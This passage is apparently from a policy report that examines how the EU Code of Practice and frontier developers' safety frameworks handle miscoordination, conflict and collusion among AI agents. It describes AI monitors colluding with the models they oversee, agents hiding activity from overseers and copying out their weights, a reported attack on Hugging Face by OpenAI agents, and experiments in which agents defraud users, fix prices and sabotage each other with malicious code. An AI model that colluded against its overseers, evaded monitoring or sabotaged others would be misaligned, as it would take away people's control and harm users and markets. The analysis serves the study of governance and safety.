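A signatory always identifies the four specified systemic risks, and it must also use the list of sources to look for others.

Once a risk is on the signatory's list, by either route, the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the signatory to develop scenarios of how the risk might materialise, run evaluations that are at least state of the art, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and continue monitoring after release. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

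None of these requirements applies to a source of risk by itself. Appendix 1.3 describes its entries as "potential" sources "for the purpose of systemic risk identification". Signatories have to consider collusion when they identify risks, but they don't have to test for it unless it contributes to a risk on their list. Even then, they have to evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a provider can argue that it has covered the risk by testing something other than collusion.

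The drafters did not explain why they made multi-agent failures sources of risk rather than risks, but the second draft from the European Commission contains a likely reason. They chose the main risks by asking whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. Collusion between different companies' agents would have done badly on the second criterion, since no single provider controls both sides. Tests for it were also scarce in 2024. An established risk such as help with biological weapons met these criteria much more easily.

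Loss of control is the specified risk to which collusion is most relevant. The Code of Practice defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen if a model's monitor secretly cooperates with it. The Code says such risks may emerge from deception, self-replication and power-seeking, among other things. It does not list collusion, although the November draft had tied collusion directly to power-seeking. Because the word "may" leaves room for other causes, a careful signatory would include a scenario in which an AI overseer colludes with the model it oversees, but a signatory could omit this and still claim to have addressed everything in the definition.

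The Code names all three categories. They also reach the duty step, because signatories commit to using the list when they assess risks. This is about the weakest duty that could qualify, and a company might satisfy it with a paragraph explaining its reasoning. The Code does not attribute the categories to a source.

### A model that negotiates with other firms' agents

Suppose a developer has signed the chapter and is about to release a frontier model. Manufacturers will use the model to negotiate with their suppliers, many of which will use their own agents, some running on the same model. The developer has to work through Measure 2.1 of the Code, which sets out how to identify systemic risks.

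The developer first lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It has to draw on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and the examples there, which include risks to economic security, and take account of outside research, past incidents and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. A conscientious developer would list at least two possibilities. Suppliers' agents and manufacturers' agents might settle into a pattern of high prices that the manufacturers pass on to their customers, or their talks might break down so often that factories run short of parts.

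Next the developer analyses the nature and sources of these risks. Here it must consider collusion, because "colluding" is on the Code's list of sources. It must also consider miscoordination and conflict, which relate to the failed talks. The developer has to analyse "relevant characteristics", so it could try to argue that these sources aren't relevant to its model. That would be hard to defend for a product whose whole purpose is to deal with other agents.

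The provider then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and it can drop collusion at this step. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model or use it.

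The market-impact condition depends mainly on how widely the model is used. In a hypothetical case, its agents handle contracts worth €50 billion a year in the EU, and collusion would raise prices by 2%, costing buyers €1 billion a year. If the developer puts the chance of this at 10 to 20%, the expected loss is €100 million to €200 million a year. If the contracts were worth only €50 million a year, the expected loss would be at most €200,000, which is too small to be systemic.

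A developer that wants to avoid the work would do better to rely on the first condition and argue that price collusion is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have learned to keep margins high, and it was far less advanced than a frontier model. Awkwardly, the best real-world evidence for collusion between algorithms then becomes a reason to leave it out.

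The AI Office could reasonably reply that petrol prices are simple numbers that every competitor can see, while a supply contract has dozens of negotiable terms. Colluding over those terms in ordinary language, without leaving evidence that a buyer would notice, might require abilities that only advanced models have. The Code of Practice also instructs signatories to apply the precautionary principle where poor data prevents a complete assessment, and to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research, so a lack of documented cases is a poor reason to drop the risk. I think the AI Office would have the stronger argument for open-ended negotiation, and the developer would have the stronger one for simple price-setting.

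If the developer keeps collusion on its list, it faces all the duties of analysis and a difficulty with risk tiers. Signatories normally sort each risk into tiers, which must be defined by capabilities and may also include propensities. But a negotiating model probably can collude, so the important question is often whether it tends to. For risks outside the specified four, the Code lets signatories use other criteria when tiers are unsuitable, and the developer would probably need that exception.

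If the developer drops collusion instead, it still has to describe its identification process in a report to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to give a separate explanation for each source it considered. The public may learn even less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The developer must also assess loss of control, whatever it decides about prices. If its tests suggested that two agents might agree on terms and conceal them from both companies, the problem would concern human control as well as the cost of parts. It would then belong in the analysis of loss of control, a specified risk that the developer cannot drop.

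### Models, systems and the agents they meet

The chapter applies to models, but multi-agent failures occur between systems. A system is the product built around a model (the trained network), including its instructions, tools and memory. Two negotiating agents may run on the same model yet behave quite differently because their owners set them up differently. A provider that tests only the bare model will miss these differences.

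Samwald and colleagues address the problem in a recital, one of the opening statements that guide how signatories read the rest. They acknowledge that the chapter covers models and not AI systems, but add that assessment should also cover what a provider can foresee about how the system around the model is built, what other software the model may become part of, and how much computing power it will have when it runs. Appendix 3.2 turns part of this into a firmer rule by requiring evaluations to match the context in which the provider expects the model to be used, for example by giving the model equivalent tools.

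This partly answers the objection. The negotiation model's developer could not test it only as a chatbot, because it knows that customers will use the model to bargain. It is less clear that the developer must test the model against another agent. The examples in the recital and in Appendix 3.2 all concern what surrounds the model inside one product, and neither passage mentions a rival's agent, which is outside that product. Other agents are arguably part of a negotiator's expected context, and the entry on "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" supports that reading, but a provider could still defend a narrower one that does not require such tests.

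Even on a generous reading, the Code has no measure that requires two providers to test their models together, though a recital on cooperation mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Two developers' models could each bargain well against copies of themselves and pass their own developer's tests, yet fail to agree with each other in half of all negotiations. Neither developer's report would show this, which is why Hammond and colleagues proposed joint testing.

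Monitoring after release may catch some of what the tests miss. A signatory that runs its own AI systems on its model must monitor the model as part of those systems. For systems that other companies run, it can choose among methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and watching public forums. It would hear about failed negotiations between agents only if a customer complained or someone wrote about them. Customers whose agents collude successfully may have no reason to complain.

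### Safeguards, insiders and incidents

The examples of safety mitigations that Samwald and colleagues list in the Code include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. These closely match the agent IDs, protocols and incident monitoring that Hammond and colleagues called for in the Multi-Agent Risks report. Signatories must adopt mitigations that are appropriate to their risks, but they can leave these out if others will do.

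The security rules are stricter. The glossary lists AI models and AI systems as "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must protect against models that sabotage their work or copy themselves out of the company, for example by isolating models from other systems. These rules would apply equally to a group of models that colluded to steal their own weights and to a single model that acted alone, so under the taxonomy's scope rule they do not count as uptake of collusion.

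Hammond and colleagues also proposed incident reporting, and the Code sets specific deadlines for it. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines apply if the signatory's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", which should cover a model that was only one of several involved. The report must include the chain of events. If agents from three companies together brought down a power grid, each signatory among them would have to report its own model's part, and the AI Office could compare the reports.

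Overpriced contracts would probably go unreported. They don't disrupt infrastructure or breach a computer system, and a 2% price rise is hard to call serious harm to property. Conflict is also likely to go unreported, because a failure to reach a deal leaves little evidence. The reporting rules therefore work best when agents cause a visible disaster, but the multi-agent risk categories also cover losses that are gradual and hard to notice.

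The weight the Code gives these entries could change without a new text. Signatories must already consider relevant information from the AI Office when they list possible risks, so a public notice from the Office about collusion between agents would make that risk harder to dismiss. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's publication of the chapter, the drafters asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously as the technology develops. They also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in the summer of 2027. Until the AI Office or a review settles how much work entries 9 and 10 require, companies will largely decide that in their own frameworks.

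## Frontier developers' safety frameworks

Developers write their safety frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have drawn on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for frontier AI regulation, including the EU AI Act and laws in California and New York.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have revised their frameworks since the Multi-Agent Risks report appeared. None of them has given miscoordination, conflict or collusion its own risk threshold.

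A framework is good evidence of what a company has publicly promised to watch for, but much weaker evidence of what its researchers do. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the policy does not cover every risk the company considers important, and that it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that go further than the policy. If Anthropic examined collusion because of the Code, the work might appear only in one of those documents.

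### How a capability threshold works

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google starts from a severe harm, such as a very damaging cyberattack, and works out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause it. It then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI.

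Next come the tests, which Google calls early warning evaluations. It runs them before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, and it tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, so that the results don't understate what a determined user could get out of it. Models can improve between tests, so Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. In simplified form, let $c(m)$ be the measured capability of model $m$, $\tau$ the critical level and $b$ the safety buffer. Then

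$$c(m) \ge \tau - b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{response plan}, \qquad c(m) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safeguards and a safety case}.$$

A safety case is a structured argument that the severe risk is now acceptably low. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 on a hacking test and the buffer is 15 points. These numbers are invented, and real thresholds also depend on expert judgement. A model that scores 60 needs nothing further, while a score of 70 prompts an analysis of how close the model is to the critical level. If the model scores 85, Google may not release it widely until it has added safeguards, such as monitoring and better resistance to jailbreaks, and an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

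Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels, on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. This reasoning is sensible if the danger comes from one model being very good at something, but the experiment with Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama model undermines it.

Anthropic's first policies worked in much the same way. Each capability level required specific mitigations, and as GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic has kept the thresholds but no longer attaches a fixed list of safeguards to each future level. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about its models. Its firm commitments to delay now apply only in certain competitive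 situations, for example when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model.

### What the companies track

The third framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "Tracked Categories". The table lists risks with thresholds separately from passing remarks about groups of agents.

| Developer | Version and date | Tracked risks | Interacting agents | Depth of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
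| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | No mention as a source of risk | Absent |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | "Structural risks" in passing, with no mention of agents | Absent |
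| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No tracked category concerns them | Absent from the tracked categories |

Google's phrase "structural risks" could include failures between agents, but Google doesn't explain it. The phrase appears only in remarks that models good at AI research may heighten misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Elsewhere, Google predicts that faster AI research will come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from any single model. It uses this prediction to argue against very costly security, since a thief who took one model's weights would get only part of the system. The taxonomy's scope rule also excludes groups of models that merely do a job faster.

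Anthropic comes close to describing a multi-agent risk in two places. It wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, who may be "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also worries that a misaligned system inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained. This would involve one model shaping another, but a single system could do it without the successor's cooperation.

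Anthropic also explains its 2026 rewrite by a "collective action problem" among rival companies, each of which might lose ground if it paused alone. Hammond and colleagues use the same idea, so someone searching quickly might mistake the passage for uptake, but it isn't about AI agents.

Other developers' early lists look similar. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in early February 2025, shortly before the Multi-Agent Risks report. Meta tracked cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft and Amazon tracked versions of the same risks, but Microsoft added advanced autonomy and Amazon added automated AI research. xAI organised its August 2025 framework around malicious use and loss of control. Only xAI published late enough to respond to the report, so the other three frameworks are better treated as a baseline.

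METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared a dozen developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The shared elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting. All of these are measures a developer takes for its own models. A list of common elements would miss a clause on collusion that only one company had, so the comparison doesn't rule one out.

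The most likely exception is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its companion technical report reaches at least the third step, because it has a chapter that names collusion as a category and tests for it. However, reporting test results is not the same as setting a threshold. The framework's red lines, or the outcomes it defines as unacceptable, seem to concern cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Collusion could be a route to loss of control, as it could under the Code, but the framework doesn't appear to track it as a separate risk.

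### Many revisions, none about groups of agents

Developers have had many opportunities to add multi-agent risks to their frameworks. Anthropic's last version before the Multi-Agent Risks report was 2.0, from October 2024. It has issued seven versions since, and at least four of them changed its thresholds. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two. In February 2026 it completely rewrote the framework. Separately that year, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once and the one for automated research twice.

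Google published version 2.0 of its safety framework on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. In version 3.1, Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It also merged misalignment, previously an exploratory category, with machine learning research, and recommended stronger security for models that reach some of the levels.

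OpenAI narrowed the list of risks in its safety framework. It published the first version in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and announced version 2 in April 2025, promising a sharper focus on the risks that matter most (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Like many failures between agents, mass manipulation harms a whole society gradually, and a test of one model captures it poorly.

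The companies track some risks that they admit they can't measure well, so the difficulty of measuring multi-agent risks is not a good reason to leave them out. Google calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent" and labels its threshold for it exploratory. Anthropic writes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", so it keeps revising it. The companies could also have set an exploratory threshold for collusion.

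### Why risks from many agents fit badly

A better excuse is that a risk may arise from a population of agents from several developers rather than from any single model in it.

Suppose that trading agents manage their owners' shares, and that each agent sells a little whenever prices fall. For every 1% drop, one agent's selling pushes the price down by a further 0.01%. With $n$ such agents, an initial fall of $s$ causes a further fall of $0.01ns$, which causes more selling, and so on. As long as $n$ is below 100, the total fall is

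$$s\left(1 + 0.01n + (0.01n)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{s}{1 - 0.01n}.$$

With 20 agents, a 1% fall grows to 1.25%, and with 90 it grows to 10%. With 100, every round of selling is as large as the one before, so the fall continues until something outside the model stops it.

If five developers each supply 20 agents, each developer can test all its own agents together, find that a 1% fall grows to 1.25%, and reasonably conclude that they are safe. But the market still crashes when all 100 agents trade together. If this leaves all the owners poorer than if their agents had kept their holdings, it counts as conflict under the Multi-Agent Risks report's definition, even though every agent was trying to protect its owner.

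A threshold framework can't distinguish the harmless market from the ruinous one, because the only thing a developer can measure in one model is its tendency to sell, which is the same in both. A threshold strict enough to prevent the crash would also forbid agents that are safe in small numbers. It is also unclear who should apply the safeguard. If one developer made its 20 agents hold their shares, it would limit the total fall to 5%, which would help everyone. But its customers would still hold shares while everyone else's agents sold, so they might well switch to a competitor.

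The companies recognise this kind of problem when it concerns safeguards. Google notes that some of its mitigations would benefit society much less unless other developers adopted them too. Anthropic goes further and includes a column of recommendations for the industry, separate from its own plans. That column would have been a natural place to recommend joint testing of agents from different companies, as Hammond and colleagues did, but in all four rows the recommendation begins with what "a frontier developer" should be able to argue about its own systems. In the trading example, the market would crash even if every developer correctly made such an argument.

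However, many groups of agents belong to one company, so this excuse does not always apply. In its account of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI says it intends to isolate agents from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but in some it lets models delegate work to other agents and lets those agents communicate. A company that runs every agent in a group can test the whole group without asking a competitor for access.

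Nor does a threshold have to be a score for one model. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation is a plausible major cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. By double speed, Anthropic means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If the usual gain in a year is a factor of 9 (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), double speed gives

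$$9^2 = 81.$$

This measures a whole research operation, however many copies of the model contribute to it. A company could track its internal agents in a similar way, for instance by deciding in advance how many unauthorised contacts between agents would make it stop a training run. But it can't easily observe a market in which most of the agents belong to others.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track are another obstacle to including multi-agent risks. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, a capability is relevant under version 2 of the framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Price-fixing by agents is a weak match for novelty, because software already seems to have fixed prices at German petrol stations, and for immediacy, because the harm builds up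 slowly. Miscoordination is usually a weak match for severity.

Collusion between a model and the AI system that monitors it is a much stronger candidate for tracking. It is plausible and fairly novel, and it could be severe and irreversible if it let a model escape human control. It is hard to measure, but version 2 also has Research Categories for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking, so OpenAI could have put collusion there while it worked on a test.

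### Did Google leave these risks out on purpose?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides some direct evidence about Google's intent. It divides the risks of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are defined as those arising from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The trading crash fits this description very well.

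Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside and concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They explain that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which are much harder for an AI developer to provide.

Google's framework has almost the same structure. One of its two main parts covers misuse, and the other covers machine learning research and misalignment. Each part cites a section of the paper by Shah and colleagues for more on safeguards. Version 3.1 also uses the paper's term "structural risks", but it sets thresholds only for the kinds of risk that the paper kept in scope. Its drafters knew the paper, so leaving out the other kinds was probably deliberate.

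That explains the omission of conflict better than the omission of collusion. When two agents faithfully serve rival owners, neither is misaligned and the problem is structural. Two agents that secretly help each other avoid oversight are misaligned, so this kind of collusion falls within the scope that Google kept. The drafters may have left it out of the part on misalignment because they thought their thresholds for single models already covered it.

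Shah and colleagues' reason is also better suited to a research paper than to a safety policy. A developer can't create new market institutions by itself, and it would be silly to promise to. But it can run its own agents in groups, publish the results and offer its models to others for joint tests.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained an exclusion so openly, but Anthropic limits its policy to "catastrophic risk", meaning harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A crash or a war that agents set off might qualify, but overpriced contracts clearly would not.

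### Whether thresholds for misalignment are enough

A defender of the companies could argue that they don't need a separate category for multi-agent risk. On this view, the worst multi-agent disasters involve agents that collude against the people in charge, which requires the ability and willingness to deceive people. The frameworks already have thresholds for such agents.

A model reaches Google's "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if it understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google then periodically reassesses the risk, including from high-stakes internal uses, and may also monitor the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets and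 that has at least a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. Anthropic expects safeguards such as restricting access, reviewing code and monitoring behaviour.

This defence has considerable merit. Most of these measures would hinder a group of agents as well as a single one. For example, an agent without network access can't use the network to recruit others. If no agent is inclined to sabotage anything, a group of them is also unlikely to conspire to do so.

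Google's level requires both awareness and stealth, but these abilities can be spread across a group of agents. One agent might understand exactly how its company monitors it but be unable to hide anything, while another can tamper with logs but doesn't know when this would be useful. Neither would reach the level, yet together they might do what it is meant to detect. The example is slightly artificial, since models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. It is more realistic when a company combines a general model with specialised ones.

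Collusion with an AI overseer would also defeat some of these safeguards, since Anthropic plans to have AI read the logs of its development work. The company recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the risk assessment, because the systems might manipulate what people see, but it doesn't say that they might do so together.

OpenAI's version of this protection has a further gap. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 takes misalignment during internal use much more seriously than version 1 did, but notes that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Two models that were good at covering for each other but mediocre at hacking would therefore not trigger them.

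The biggest problem with the defence is that it assumes the worst cases all involve agents acting against their overseers. An agent can escalate a crisis while doing its best for its own country, as agents did in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, and a threshold for stealth or sabotage won't detect this. Existing thresholds therefore cover much of the danger that agents will collude against their overseers, although they would cover it better if the companies tested for collusion directly. They do almost nothing about conflict between loyal agents, and nothing about agents that fail to coordinate without any deception.

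### OpenAI's rewrite after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack probably gave companies their strongest reason to add groups of agents to their safety frameworks.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI said its new safety measures were not solely a response to the attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. So even the decision to revise the framework can't be attributed solely to the misbehaviour of a group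 of agents.

Most of the measures that OpenAI described in August were general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company isolated workloads from networks and introduced a multi-stage monitoring system. Classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%, which is a serious expense for a company. The system could catch agents that are cooperating, but it also uses AI systems to investigate other AI systems, so it would be worth testing for collusion between them.

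Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave senior staff on other teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that is right, it may be unclear who is responsible for a risk that cuts across those areas.

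OpenAI kept using its old framework through the autumn. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra as critical for cybersecurity under that framework. On 28 September, it published guidelines for safety cases before and during training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In mid-November, it rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same three categories as before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November.

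OpenAI's other documents do show that it learned something about groups of agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes tests of whether models can communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. Contact that the developer has tried to prevent is at least a precursor to collusion, so on a generous reading the document reaches the third step of the scale, although it doesn't use the word "collusion". EconoTimes adds that OpenAI has teams of its models try to break out of their isolated computing environments. This tests containment against a group, but because the models are told to cooperate, it provides little evidence of whether agents would do so unprompted.

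These tests are useful, and a developer that ran them before July might have avoided problems that summer. But they don't set a threshold, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much contact between agents would lead the company to hold back a model.

OpenAI also has a separate framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, which it released in September with six initial reports. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the cases included models using software repositories or websites to communicate and share information. The framework is close to the incident reporting that Hammond and colleagues asked for, except that OpenAI decides what to report. The same article notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public.

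OpenAI's latest proposal goes back to single models. On 30 November it called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the common yardsticks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

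$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower figure. One copy of a model has exactly the same perplexity as a thousand copies that are exchanging messages, so the yardstick can't distinguish between them. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations, and one of those could be a test of agents in a group.

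## What developers test and what incidents have shown

Researchers test AI agents in groups, even though the leading developers' frameworks don't require it. Published work on this is fairly new. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review from before the Multi-Agent Risks report, found no company paper that was mainly about multi-agent safety. It cautioned that this understated the companies' interest, since Google DeepMind, for example, had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. By August 2026, experiments had been published on all three risk categories, and a group of agents had attacked a real company.

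A published test shows that a developer has paid attention to a risk, but it doesn't oblige the developer to repeat the test or to hold back a model that does badly. A test alone therefore can't move a category past the third step on the scale used here.

### Ten fraudsters on a simulated social network

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most direct test of collusion to accompany a safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models from other developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, for collusion and six other risks.

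The laboratory defines collusion as agents secretly collaborating to get round the rules or aims of the system's designer, at other people's expense. Hammond and colleagues' definition requires neither secrecy nor a designer. The Shanghai definition allows for tacit collusion, so it could cover pricing programs that never exchange messages, though it is unclear which designer's rules or aims they would be getting round in an ordinary petrol market. The chapter credits the Multi-Agent Risks report for the idea that agents can amplify threats by sharing information and dividing up roles, but gives no source for its definition of collusion.

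The experiment takes place on a simulated social network with public posts, private messages and pretend money transfers. One hundred agents, all running the model Qwen-2.5-32B, play ordinary users. Ten more run the model under test, with instructions to defraud the others. They can message one another and choose whether to cooperate. The researchers prepared 140 posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, and measured

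$$R_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\text{ordinary agents defrauded}}{\text{all ordinary agents}}, \qquad R_{\text{conv}} = \frac{\text{private conversations that end in fraud}}{\text{all private conversations with fraudsters}}.$$

These are some of the results:

| Model playing the fraudsters | $R_{\text{pop}}$ | $R_{\text{conv}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17% | 64.0% |
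| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 11% | 76.5% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in over three quarters of its conversations but defrauded only 11 users, so it can't have had many conversations. The researchers noticed that models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused the task when the harmful intent was obvious. Llama 3.1 405B never succeeded in private, and its four victims sent money in response to public posts.

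The researchers conclude that more capable models have more potential to collude. The table is weak evidence for this, because both measures count fraud, and an agent committing fraud alone could score high on either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini also defrauded about as many users as Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers stopped the ten fraudsters from coordinating. The share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the success rate of conversations fell from 60.2% to 35%. Under the taxonomy's scope rule, the 17% is ordinary misuse and only the other 24 percentage points are due to collusion. The laboratory reports this comparison only for the model with the most victims, so the effect may be smaller for other models.

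The experimenters also gave the fraudsters a shared criminal goal at the start. The test is therefore good evidence that cooperation makes fraud more effective, but it provides little evidence about whether agents would start to collude without such a goal.

The laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for most of its risks, and proposes a numerical warning level for self-replication. It sets no threshold for collusion, arguing that the danger depends on people and society as well as on what a model can do. The same difficulty arose with the trading agents. The chapter therefore stays at the third step, with partial attribution.

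In the next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven risk areas in February 2026 and kept collusion on the list without a new experiment. They also studied agents that rewrote their own standing instructions after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Attacks on these agents became less likely to succeed, perhaps because many of the posts were about security. This suggests that contact between agents can make them safer. The study concerns how agents influence one another, so it is closer to the risk factor of network effects than to any of the three failures.

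### Claude agents in groups

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, released a broader set of experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. The paper covers all three categories, but it doesn't present them as a set and doesn't appear to credit the Multi-Agent Risks report.

Miscoordination was easy to produce. The team gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but completed few of them because the changes clashed and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided clashes by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still got their changes accepted. The games were bad whichever model built them, so better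 coordination alone wouldn't have produced a good one.

Another experiment isolates the problem better. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Assuming all four agents wanted the best choice, these failures are miscoordination in the strict sense, caused by information asymmetry, one of the seven risk factors.

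To test for collusion, the team had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since fierce competition would also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't give the prices, so readers can't tell how far above cost they were.

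Such agents would hold prices up because doing so can earn more over repeated rounds than undercutting. Suppose a product costs four sellers 10 per unit, they all charge 15, and they split 100 sales equally each round. Each earns $25 \times 5 = 125$ per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 wins every sale and earns 499 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Four rounds at the high price would have earned it 500. If the game is likely to last longer than that, the agent earns more for its owner by colluding.

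In the most striking experiment, which was on conflict, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other with malicious code. All three users presumably wanted a working program, so this was not a pure win-or-lose contest, even though only one language could win. Hours of sabotage served the users worse than asking a person which language to use would have, so the case meets the definition of conflict.

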